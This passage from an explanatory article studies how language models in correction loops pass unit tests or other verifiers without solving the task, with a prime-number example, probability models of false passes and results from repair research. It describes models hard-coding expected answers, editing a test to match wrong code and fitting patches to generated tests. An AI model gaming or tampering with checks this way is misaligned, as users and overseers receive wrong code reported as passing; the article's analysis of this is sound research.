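# Gameable external verifiers in language-model correction loops

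## How a model corrects its work against an outside check

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often get a task wrong on the first try. A common remedy is a correction loop, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a verdict on it and revises, repeating this until a stopping rule ends the loop. In software work the verdict usually comes from unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the output with the answer the test's author expected. In mathematics it may come from a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. For other tasks, people use a scoring script or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's output. These are all external verifiers, because they don't rely on the working model's own judgement.

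An external verifier almost always checks less than the user wants. For example, the user wants a program that behaves correctly on every input, but the tests try only some inputs. When a model revises its program until the tests pass, whether it has done the task depends on how much of the task the tests cover and how the model got them to pass. A verifier is gameable when an attempt can satisfy it without solving the task. This matters most when nobody is reviewing the work. Anthropic's *Best practices*, its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, describes a runnable check as "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from".

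### The parts of the loop

The loop begins with a task and a specification of what the user wants. The specification may be one sentence or forty pages, and some of it may exist only in the user's head. The model writes an attempt. The verifier checks it and returns a bare pass or fail, a score, or a message that gives the failed test, the input, the expected value and the value that the code returned. The model receives this feedback and writes a revision. Depending on the stopping rule, the loop may end when all tests pass, when the budget of attempts or time runs out, or when the model marks the work as finished.

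More detailed feedback helps a model find its mistakes, but it can also reveal the answers to the tests. A model that sees only "fail" knows there is a mistake and has to search for it. The mistake is much easier to find when the feedback shows that the function returned True for the input 4 where the test expected False, but the model then also knows the answer to that test.

In a coding agent (a language model with access to tools such as a command line), the whole exchange takes place in text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for work on a user's own machine. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that runs the test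 suite. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model therefore reads the test results in the same text as the user's request and the record of its own earlier steps. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls.

In this basic loop, the turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call, whether or not the tests have passed. The agent delivers its code by using tool calls to change files on the machine, and it can change the tests in the same way if they are in a folder it can write to.

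Anthropic lists several ways for developers to tighten the stopping rule. The user can prompt the agent to run the check and keep working until it passes. A separate evaluator can re-check a stated goal after every turn. A script can block the turn from ending while the check fails, but Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks, so a finished turn does not prove that the check passed. A fresh model can also try to refute the result.

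Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page from its training course, separates the feedback used throughout a task from a final check by a verifier with a fresh context, which keeps the assumptions behind the code from affecting the verdict. The same separation applies to tests, because a test that the agent has run thirty times has influenced the code it checks, while a test run only once, after the work is finished, has not.

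### Why outside checks came to be preferred

A model can also be asked to review its own answer without an outside check. This requires only another prompt, and it could work if recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure, which it named intrinsic self-correction. The researchers prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. On a sample of 200 grade-school word problems from the dataset GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers attributed these declines to the models' inability to judge properly whether their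 own reasoning was correct.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-4's score on the word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The loop stops as soon as the answer is right, so the model never revises a right answer and the score cannot fall. Switching options at random would also raise the score on multiple-choice questions. Any loop that stops the first time an answer passes its check benefits in the same way, but a test suite, unlike an answer key, may be wrong, and each further try is another chance to stop on a wrong answer.

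Having copies of a model criticise one another did not help much either. Huang and colleagues compared such a debate with a plain majority vote on the word problems, using nine responses for each. The debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research up to May 2024. It divided correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and refinement, and argued that feedback is the bottleneck. Models can refine an answer when they get reliable feedback, but the survey found no sound demonstration that prompting alone makes them produce such feedback on their own work in general tasks. Some apparent successes had relied on answer keys, and others on a first prompt so poor that almost any second prompt would have improved the result. The exceptions to this finding were tasks where checking is unusually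 easy, such as listing politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately, or writing a sentence that must contain five given words.

Kamoi and colleagues report that correction worked where reliable external feedback existed, and running the code was a leading example. This finding did much to justify the loops that coding agents now use, but it applies only when the feedback is reliable. A test suite is reliable only as far as its tests follow the specification.

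Both papers studied models that are now several generations old, and their blanket negative conclusion no longer holds. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods on common sense, mathematics and code generation, reports that these methods can raise accuracy, but that models built to reason at length before answering gain little from them and take much more time. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback and found an improvement on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results.

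Models improved more on tasks whose answers were easier to check. The improvement was largest on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These solutions are hard to find but simple to check. Review removed about 66% of the initial errors on average and spoiled at most 2.1% of answers. On two sets of hard reasoning and knowledge questions, the models spoiled up to 13.25% of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that figure on the multiple-choice part of one set, where it corrected only 12.75%, so its score fell slightly. The strongest model gained less than most of the others. Stav and colleagues did not test code writing, so their results apply to coding agents only by analogy. Still, the results fit the older survey's account better than the older experiment's title: self-review helps where the model can carry out the check itself,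 and elsewhere it spoils some correct answers.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a measurement of how much running tests helps an agent. In this benchmark, an agent rebuilds a software project from a deliberately vague request and may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The result is scored on test cases that each pair an input with the expected output. The agent can obtain the public cases while it works, but the rest stay hidden until the final scoring. In one experiment on 50 of the smaller projects, the researchers placed the public cases in the agent's workspace as ready-to-run files. The share of all cases that the model GLM-5.1 passed rose from 37.4% to 61.8%.

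The files gave the agent little new information, because it could have learned the same examples by asking in either condition. But they let it run the code immediately, see how the actual output differed from the expected output, and fix the code. The share of withheld requirements that the agent recovered by asking questions even fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.2%. Providing the files moved the score more than any other change the researchers made to this model's set-up on these projects.

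This result comes from one model on small projects, though, and the total includes the public cases, so some of the rise may come from code that fits the examples. Peng and colleagues report that the gain extended to the "enhanced" cases, extra tests of boundary conditions that no agent sees, which suggests that much of it was real. A model that reviewed the source code rated its design lower with the files than without, 38.5 against 43.2, but this is weak evidence because the drop is small and the ratings agree only moderately with human ones. The instructions also tell the agent that the task is complete only when the public cases pass from a clean build, and all six models in the main comparison did better on public cases than on enhanced ones.

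### One function and four tests

A small example shows how passing tests can mislead. The specification asks for a function `is_prime(n)` that returns True if the whole number n is prime and False otherwise. The only tests in the agent's folder use the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 7, and expect True for all but 4. These are visible tests, meaning that the model can use their content or results while it works. Someone else holds five hidden tests, with the inputs 1, 9, 11, 25 and 97, which the model never sees and which are used only to judge the finished work.

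Suppose that the first attempt returns True for every number above 1. It fails on 4. The model reads the message and revises the function to accept odd numbers only, which repairs 4 and breaks 2. The next revision adds an exception for 2, all four tests pass, and the loop stops with this:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 2 or n % 2 == 1
```

Each revision was a sensible response to the feedback, but the function classifies 9 as prime and gives the wrong answer for 26 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

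A correct version tries to divide n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The model can pass the tests more quickly by hard-coding the expected answers in a single line, `return n in (2, 3, 7)`. It can also keep its first attempt, `return n > 1`, and edit the test for 4 to expect True.

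| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 and every odd number | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Lookup of the tested inputs | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Every number above 1, with one test edited | 4 of 4 (3 before the edit) | 3 of 5 |

All four versions pass the visible tests, but only trial division is correct. The other three are false passes, meaning wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The odd-number rule and the lookup are examples of test overfitting, in which code passes the visible tests but fails hidden tests of the same specification. Researchers measure this by the hidden-test gap, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. For the odd-number rule, the gap is 100% minus 40%, or 60 percentage points. The edited test is an example of test tampering, a change to the tests, the scoring code or their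 surroundings that lets a wrong solution pass.

Tampering can also produce the opposite error, a false rejection, in which the verifier rejects a correct solution. Trial division correctly returns False for 4, so the edited suite would now reject that solution. A test author who believes that 1 is prime would also cause a false rejection, without any tampering.

Hidden tests also cover only a sample of possible inputs, so a wrong rule can pass them all. The odd-number rule would have passed if the five hidden inputs had been 8, 10, 11, 12 and 13.

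The error counts above measure how often the code is wrong, not whether the model knowingly took a shortcut. The lookup looks like the more deliberate evasion, but it errs on 22 of the numbers from 1 to 100, fewer than the odd-number rule. Here, a model takes a shortcut knowingly if it has written in its working notes, or would write if asked, that the code does not meet the specification. This need not imply anything about the model's inner life. The loop can produce the odd-number rule without any sign of such knowledge, but a model could also write the same line after noting that 9 will come out wrong and that no test covers it.

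A lookup table is stronger evidence of a knowing shortcut, since almost any model that can write the table would know that it doesn't define primality. But the model may have labelled the table a placeholder and told the user. An agent can also take a shortcut and still produce a correct result, as when it writes trial division and then deletes a test that it expects to fail.

Test results therefore cannot show what the model intended. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that functional tests cannot distinguish a narrowly hard-coded solution from a maintainable one, so they also had a model review the source code. Such a review can find a lookup table, but evidence of why the model wrote it has to come from the model's written reasoning, its report to the user, or its behaviour on the same task when it cannot see the tests. The remedies also differ. A visible test for 9 would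 expose the odd-number rule and push the next revision towards trial division, whereas a model that writes lookup tables can add an entry for 9.

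## What a pass is worth when the model tries until it passes

The prime-number example shows that wrong code can pass. How often a loop accepts wrong code depends on how often the model is right, how lenient the tests are and how many attempts the loop allows.

### The chance that an accepted solution is correct

Three probabilities describe a single attempt at a problem. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt is correct, *a* the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and *b* the chance that the tests refuse a correct one. A correct pass then has probability *p*(1 − *b*), and a false pass has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Dividing the chance of a correct pass by the chance of any pass gives:

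P(correct given pass) = *p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time, and the tests pass every correct attempt and one wrong attempt in ten. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are correct and pass, and 7 of the 70 wrong ones also pass, so 30 of the 37 passes, or 81%, are correct. If the model solves the problem only 2% of the time, the same tests pass 2 correct attempts and 9.8 wrong ones, and only 17% of passes are correct. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease with a test that is usually right, most positive results are false alarms.

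A pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by (1 − *b*)/*a*, which is ten in this example. After a pass, the code is likely to be correct if the odds started at 30 to 70, but still unlikely to be if they started at 2 to 98. For a pass to be correct 90% of the time, the tests could let through at most about 1 in 21 wrong attempts on the easier problem and about 1 in 441 on the harder one.

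False rejections also make a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. If the tests rejected half of all correct attempts, the 81% would fall to 68% and the 17% to 9%. A loop makes this worse, because after each false rejection the model revises code that was already correct.

### One hundred problems

Now suppose the model gets 100 problems, 50 easy (*p* = 0.3) and 50 hard (*p* = 0.02), still with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0. With one attempt at each, about 24 solutions pass on average. Of these, 16 are correct and about 8 are wrong, so 66% of the passes are correct.

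If the model keeps making independent attempts at each problem until one passes, all 100 problems eventually pass, because even on a hard problem each attempt has an 11.8% chance of passing. The easy problems yield about 41 correct solutions and the hard ones about 8, for a total of 49 correct and 51 wrong. Retrying therefore raises the number of correct solutions from 16 to 49, but it also raises the number of accepted wrong solutions from about 8 to 51. A user who looks only at the test results sees the pass rate rise from 24% to 100%.

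The model could have solved those 51 problems, but the loop stopped when a wrong attempt passed the tests, before it reached a correct one. If the tests never accepted wrong code, the same procedure would eventually have found a correct solution to all 100 problems, and a proof checker comes close to that ideal.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems passed | Correct | Wrong | Share of all passes that are correct | Share correct among passes on the last attempt allowed |
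|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 53 | 33 | 20 | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 68 | 40 | 28 | 59% | 46% |
| 10 | 85 | 46 | 39 | 54% | 25% |
| 20 | 96 | 48 | 48 | 50% | 17% |
| No limit | 100 | 49 | 51 | 49% | |

The last column shows that late passes deserve less trust than early ones, because the problems still open after many attempts are mostly hard. The attempts are independent, and a pass on the tenth attempt at an easy problem is still correct 81% of the time. But an attempt fails 63% of the time on an easy problem and 88% on a hard one, so after nine failures, on average fewer than one easy problem remains, along with about 16 hard ones. A pass on the tenth attempt therefore almost always belongs to a hard problem. Someone who doesn't know which problems are hard can use the number of failed attempts as a clue.

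*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general result for a single problem. If *s* is the chance that an attempt passes, the chance of ending up with a correct solution after N independent attempts is P(correct given pass) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N). More attempts push the second factor towards 1, but the overall chance can never exceed P(correct given pass).

Real problem sets vary in difficulty at least as much as the invented one. In data that Iyengar re-analysed, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

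How many attempts to allow depends on how harmful a false pass is. If a correct solution has a value of 1 and a false pass does harm *c*, another attempt is worthwhile only while more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of its passes are correct. If the harm equals the value, the threshold is one half, and the best limit in this example is four attempts. If the harm is twice the value, the threshold is two thirds. The share of first-attempt passes that are correct is just below that, so the user does best not to run the model at all, even if computing is free.

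### What happened with real tests

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave good reason to let models try many times. They drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved slightly more issues than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the price.

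On the coding tasks, the same tests selected the solutions and scored them, so a false pass counted as a solved problem. The mathematics problems had no automatic check that could pick out the right attempt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the researchers picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the method that gained most over the same range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

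Brown and colleagues also found faults in the software tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky test suites, which can return different verdicts on the same code, so a loop can stop when wrong code passes by chance. In CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, they ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of those problems allow several right outputs while the tests accept only one, so the model has to keep trying until it happens to produce that one.

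Counting false passes takes a stricter check than the one the loop uses. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built such a check, called EvalPlus, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. They started from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, and generated many more test inputs, some with a language model and some by making small changes to existing inputs. The extended suite, HumanEval+, lowered the measured pass rates of the 26 models they evaluated by as much as 28.9%. According to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that uses these suites, the average number of tests per problem rose from 10 to 784 for HumanEval and from 3 to 105 for MBPP, a similar set of basic Python problems. The number of tests matters less than which mistakes they catch. Liu and colleagues also made a version of HumanEval+ with 47 times fewer tests that was about as effective.

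Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the two sets of tests to measure how often code that passes is wrong. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and treated the extended suites as ground truth. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. They collected at least 200 attempts per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They removed problems where the two sets of tests contradicted each other or the extended tests were broken, which left 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP problems. If the extended tests missed some errors, the true number of false passes would be higher than measured.

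Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, and that share fell almost linearly as accuracy on a single attempt rose. Most of this difference came from problems with poor tests. On 70 HumanEval problems and 128 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct. In one HumanEval problem, for example, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an older model, wrote a function that also converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

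The comparison between models leads to a strict limit. Suppose that a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, and that a weak model's passes are correct 80% of the time. The weak model can retry forever, and its accepted solutions will still be correct only 80% of the time. In general, a weak model can never catch up by retrying if

P(strong model correct on one attempt) > P(weak model correct given pass)

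Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match GPT-4o through repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues had reported that weak models overtook GPT-4o this way on CodeContests, a competition programming benchmark. The two results are compatible because Brown and colleagues counted any solution that passed the tests as correct, and the CodeContests tests are more thorough than those of earlier benchmarks.

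The researchers then tested how penalizing false passes changes the best number of attempts. For each HumanEval problem, they shuffled the 200 attempts and took the first one to pass within a limit of K. A correct solution earned 1 point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and no pass scored 0. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. With a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four models they show, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts because, as the table above illustrates, most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones dropped out early. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much gentler for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

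They also fitted a statistical model with easy and hard problems to the measured results of Llama 3.1 8B. In their fit, 58% of the problems were easy, and Llama solved the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. Wrong attempts passed the tests 25% of the time, and correct attempts always passed. With these values, a pass on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, on the second 58% and on the third 42%. The chance that a pass is correct falls much faster here than in the invented example because a single failure is strong evidence that the problem is hard.

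The models in these results are now outdated, and all the problems are short. In October 2026, Iyengar re-analyzed the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so the strongest model in the comparison is still GPT-4o. Across 17 models on HumanEval, *a*, the share of wrong attempts that passed, rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Three models showed the same ordering on the public tests of CodeContests.

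This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false passes, because Stroebl and colleagues divided the false passes by all passes, while Iyengar divided them by all wrong attempts. A strong model makes fewer wrong attempts, so false passes can be a smaller share of its passes even though a larger share of its wrong attempts pass. For example, with invented accuracies of 85% for the strong model and 10% for the weak one, the strong model's passes are correct 95% of the time at *a* = 0.31, and the weak model's are correct 88% of the time at *a* = 0.015.

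This means that *a* depends on the model as well as the tests, so it has to be measured again when a better model takes over. It also matters for strong models on problems at the edge of their ability. If the 31% held on a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a pass would be correct only 6% of the time. Iyengar's figure is an average over problems of all kinds, so the exact number is only a rough guide, but a capable model's wrong code is probably harder to catch because it is closer to being right.

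### When the model sees why it failed

All these calculations assume independent attempts. In a real correction loop, each revision starts from the last failure, so both *p* and *a* can change from round to round. A message that shows the wrong output can help the model find the actual mistake, which raises *p*. It can also lead the model to patch only the case that failed, as happened with the odd-number rule for primes, which raises *a*.

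Suppose feedback raises *p* from 0.02 to 0.10 on one of the hard problems above. If *a* stays at 0.1, the value of a pass rises from 17% to 53%. If feedback also raises *a* to 0.5, the value of a pass is 18%, almost unchanged, although the chance of passing rises from 12% to 55%. Feedback makes a pass more trustworthy only if it raises the odds of a correct attempt by a larger factor than it raises *a*. A rising pass rate can't show which of the two grew by the larger factor.

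The simple model also uses the same *a* for every problem, although some problems have far worse tests than others. It assumes that wrong attempts are independent, but a language model often repeats the same mistake. If the tests miss that mistake, the first attempt passes, and if they catch it, ten more attempts may fail too. A language model that can read the tests can also write code to fit them, which in the extreme case brings *a* close to 1. Agents that repair code repositories against visible tests and searches that try many versions of a large program both face this risk.

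There is good evidence that feedback helps models pass. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four rounds of repair on HumanEval and on a 257-problem version of MBPP, returning the error message after each failure. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, with 76–95% of the gain coming in the first two rounds. On HumanEval, four of the models also made five independent attempts at each problem. Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with independent attempts, and repair used less than half as much text. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with independent attempts (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). However, the independent attempts used a more random setting for generating text, so the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions.

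This study used the same tests for feedback and the final score, so it could not count false passes. Arimbur suggests that scores rose more on MBPP because the models started lower and the problems are shorter. False passes are a particular concern there, though, because MBPP has only about three tests per problem, and wrong code can pass three tests more easily than ten. Running the finished programs on the extended suites would show how much of the gain was real.

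Later repairs help less than early ones. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran four existing repair tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat loop for up to ten repairs each. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. They used three low-cost models, Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and measured the share of tasks completed after every step. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain in all six set-ups, and after five to seven, further repairs added almost nothing. With INTERVENOR, a code-writing tool tested on HumanEval, the first repair raised the completion rate by 6.7% on average relative to the step before, the third by 1.2% and the tenth by 0.2%.

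When the first prompt to the tool OpenCodeInterpreter included the tests, the first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6%. When the model saw test results only after a failure, its first attempts mostly failed and the first repair raised the rate by 871%. From the third repair on, the two versions improved at nearly the same slow pace. The problem descriptions probably left out details the model needed and could learn only from the tests. If so, the tests are partly the specification, and fitting the code to them is partly what the user wants.

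Kiecker and colleagues scored every step for the code-translation tool on a full set of held-out tests. The first repair still raised the completion rate by 31.7% on average, so the feedback improved the code, at least in that set-up. In the other set-ups, the score came mostly from automated checks like those that drove the repairs, and the researchers acknowledge that such checks can miss errors in what the code does. They also ran many configurations only once, and stronger models may need fewer repairs.

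The number of useful repair rounds varies. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) had models fix software builds across two types of processor. In one direction, GPT-5's success rate rose by 26.38% after three rounds of feedback, while some other models made most of their repairs in the first two rounds and gained little or nothing in the third. *SAFEdit* (2026), a paper on code editing, reports that an earlier study, *The Art of Repair*, found smaller gains with each round and, in some settings, worse results because of overfitting.

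Falling gains fit the idea that the problems left in later rounds are the hard ones, but they don't alone show that late passes are false. The kind of error that survives also fits this idea. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code uses something undefined, but only about 45% of failures where the code ran and gave a wrong answer. On one problem, Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong answers and passed on its fourth attempt. Arimbur counts this as persistence solving a logical error. That may well be right, but the only evidence is a pass on the same tests that had guided the three revisions.

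## Code repaired to fit the visible tests

Automatic program repair tools existed before language models that write code, and many of them were correction loops driven by a program's tests. In 2015, two research groups checked the repairs by means other than the tests that had guided them and found that many were wrong.

### Repair tools before language models

GenProg, one of the best-studied of these tools, starts with a C program that fails at least one test. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, runs the tests on each variant, and builds further variants from the ones that pass more tests. It stops when a variant passes every test or time runs out. Two other tools, RSRepair and AE, search for the same kind of change in different ways. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs, and AE's developers reported 54 of the same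 105.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined GenProg's 414 patches, first by rerunning the tests and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Only 110 patches gave the right output on every test they had supposedly passed. The rest had passed because the checking scripts were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the language could count as a pass.

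The researchers then studied the 110 patches that did pass. Only 5 of them, less than 5%, were correct, and these covered 2 of the 105 defects. For each incorrect patch, the researchers wrote a new test that exposed the error.

Of the 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or making a function return or exit early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. One defect in libtiff was a badly written check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that could let attackers run their own code.

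Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to show how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

They also repaired the scripts, added the new tests and ran GenProg again on the cases where it had failed. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. Better tests brought *a*, the chance that a wrong attempt passes, close to zero, but *p*, the chance of a correct attempt, was also close to zero because GenProg could rarely have built a correct patch from the changes available to it. With the stronger tests, GenProg failed instead of returning wrong patches, which is better for the user but doesn't repair the program.

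In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with a second test suite. They collected 998 faulty student submissions for six small C programs assigned in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification. The researchers produced the other by running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to reach every branch of it, on the instructor's own solution. They gave a repair tool one set and used the other to judge the result.

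The researchers gave GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) the 778 versions that failed some of the instructor's tests. They varied how many of those tests the tools could use, from a quarter to all of them, and ran each combination 20 times. Each tool found a passing patch for more than half of the faulty programs. These patches passed all the tests the tool had used, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests, a hidden-test gap of 25 percentage points.

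The gap was smaller when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. Patches guided by the instructor's tests also did much better on the generated tests than patches guided by the generated tests did on the instructor's. Repair was especially risky for programs that already passed most of their tests, because it was at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. This is a concern for coding agents, which often modify software that mostly works.

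The students also overfitted. They could submit a program as often as they liked and learn how many tests it passed, but they never saw the tests. Smith and colleagues judged the students' final versions in the same way and found that the tools did no worse than these beginners. Apparently, a pass count alone was enough for people to end up with code that passed the instructor's tests but failed others.

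Le, Thung and colleagues found in 2018 that overfitting also occurs in tools that work out a patch by logical analysis of the program, so GenProg's random edits were not the only cause. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is inherent in repairing code without a full specification, because tests only partly define what is correct. That is a good reason not to expect any test suite to remove the problem completely, though the results of giving the tools more tests show that some suites are better than others.

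Qi and colleagues concluded that a repair tool needs information beyond a passing test suite. A language model has some of this information because it can read a description of the fault and has learned from a great deal of working code. It is therefore much less likely than GenProg to delete a feature by accident, but it may still write repairs that pass the visible tests without fixing the fault.

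### Repairing real issues against a generated test

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured this on 449 real issues from Python projects. The models worked on whole repositories and revised their code after a failure, whereas Stroebl and colleagues had counted false passes among independent attempts at short problems.

People who report a bug rarely supply a test for it, and the project's existing tests usually cover only what already works. Many systems for resolving issues therefore have a language model write a test from the issue description. The benchmark also has acceptance tests, which the project's developers wrote when they fixed the issue and which stay hidden until the end.

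The procedure begins with two existing tools, Agentless, which writes an initial patch, and e-Otter++, which writes a test that should reproduce the fault. Both use the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code, the loop accepts the patch and stops at once.

Otherwise, the model acts as a critic. It receives the test, the functions that the patch changed and the logs from both runs, and decides whether to revise the code or the test. The loop also collects extra context: the line that probably contains the fault, the relevant line of the issue, and any function the model asks to see. The model then writes the revision. If the test still doesn't fail on the old code and pass on the new, a reward determines whether the next round starts from the revised pair of code and test or from the previous one:

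reward = ⅓ (test fails on old code) + ⅓ (test passes on new code) + ⅓ (coverage)

The first two terms are 0 or 1. Coverage is the share of the deleted and added lines that run during the test. The revision replaces the previous pair only if its reward is higher, and the loop runs for at most 15 rounds.

For example, a test that fails on both versions and runs 8 of 10 changed lines earns (1 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. A test that passes on both versions and runs all ten lines earns 0.67, although it no longer detects the fault. The loop can't accept that test and its patch as finished, but it can carry them into the next round. If the code and the test are based on the same misreading of the issue, they can earn the full reward of 1, because no term compares either with the issue. Ahmed and colleagues add that the coverage term may push a patch towards fitting the generated test's path through the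 code.

They count a patch as overfitted if it passes the generated test but fails the hidden acceptance tests or breaks the project's existing tests. The table shows the results for the initial patches and for those that began passing the generated test during the loop.

| Model | Patches | Passed the generated test | Of these, overfitted | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Initial | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
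| | Added by the loop | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |
| | Total | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Initial | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| | Added by the loop | 22 | 13 | 59.1% |
| | Total | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

With Claude, 220 of the initial patches failed the generated test and went into the loop. After up to 15 rounds, 22 of them passed, but only 8 of those resolved the issue. One of those 8 issues already had a correct initial patch, which the generated test had wrongly rejected. In two other cases, the loop replaced a patch that resolved the issue with one that did not. The net gain was therefore 5 resolved issues from 22 newly accepted patches.

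Claude's patches were correct 78% of the time when they passed the generated test on the first attempt, but only 36% of the time when they passed after revision. For GPT-4o, the figures were 67% and 41%. Later passes were also less reliable in the previous section, because the remaining problems were harder. Here the feedback may also have led the model to fit its code to the test. Separating the two causes would require comparing the revised patches with fresh patches for the same issues that pass the same generated test. Ahmed and colleagues also did not try to determine how often the fault lay in the patch and how often in the generated test.

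### One issue in Django

An example from Django, a Python web framework, shows how a patch can come to fit its test. Django's JSONField is a field type that stores data as JSON. According to the issue, the administration pages displayed these values in Python's notation when the field was read-only. A value that should have appeared as `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, with single quotes, which JSON doesn't allow.

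The initial patch passed the value to a function called `prepare_value`. The generated test took the example from the issue and checked that it appeared with double quotes. The patch failed, so the loop revised it to this:

```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

`json.dumps` converts a Python value to JSON text. The example now came out correctly, the test passed, and the loop stopped.

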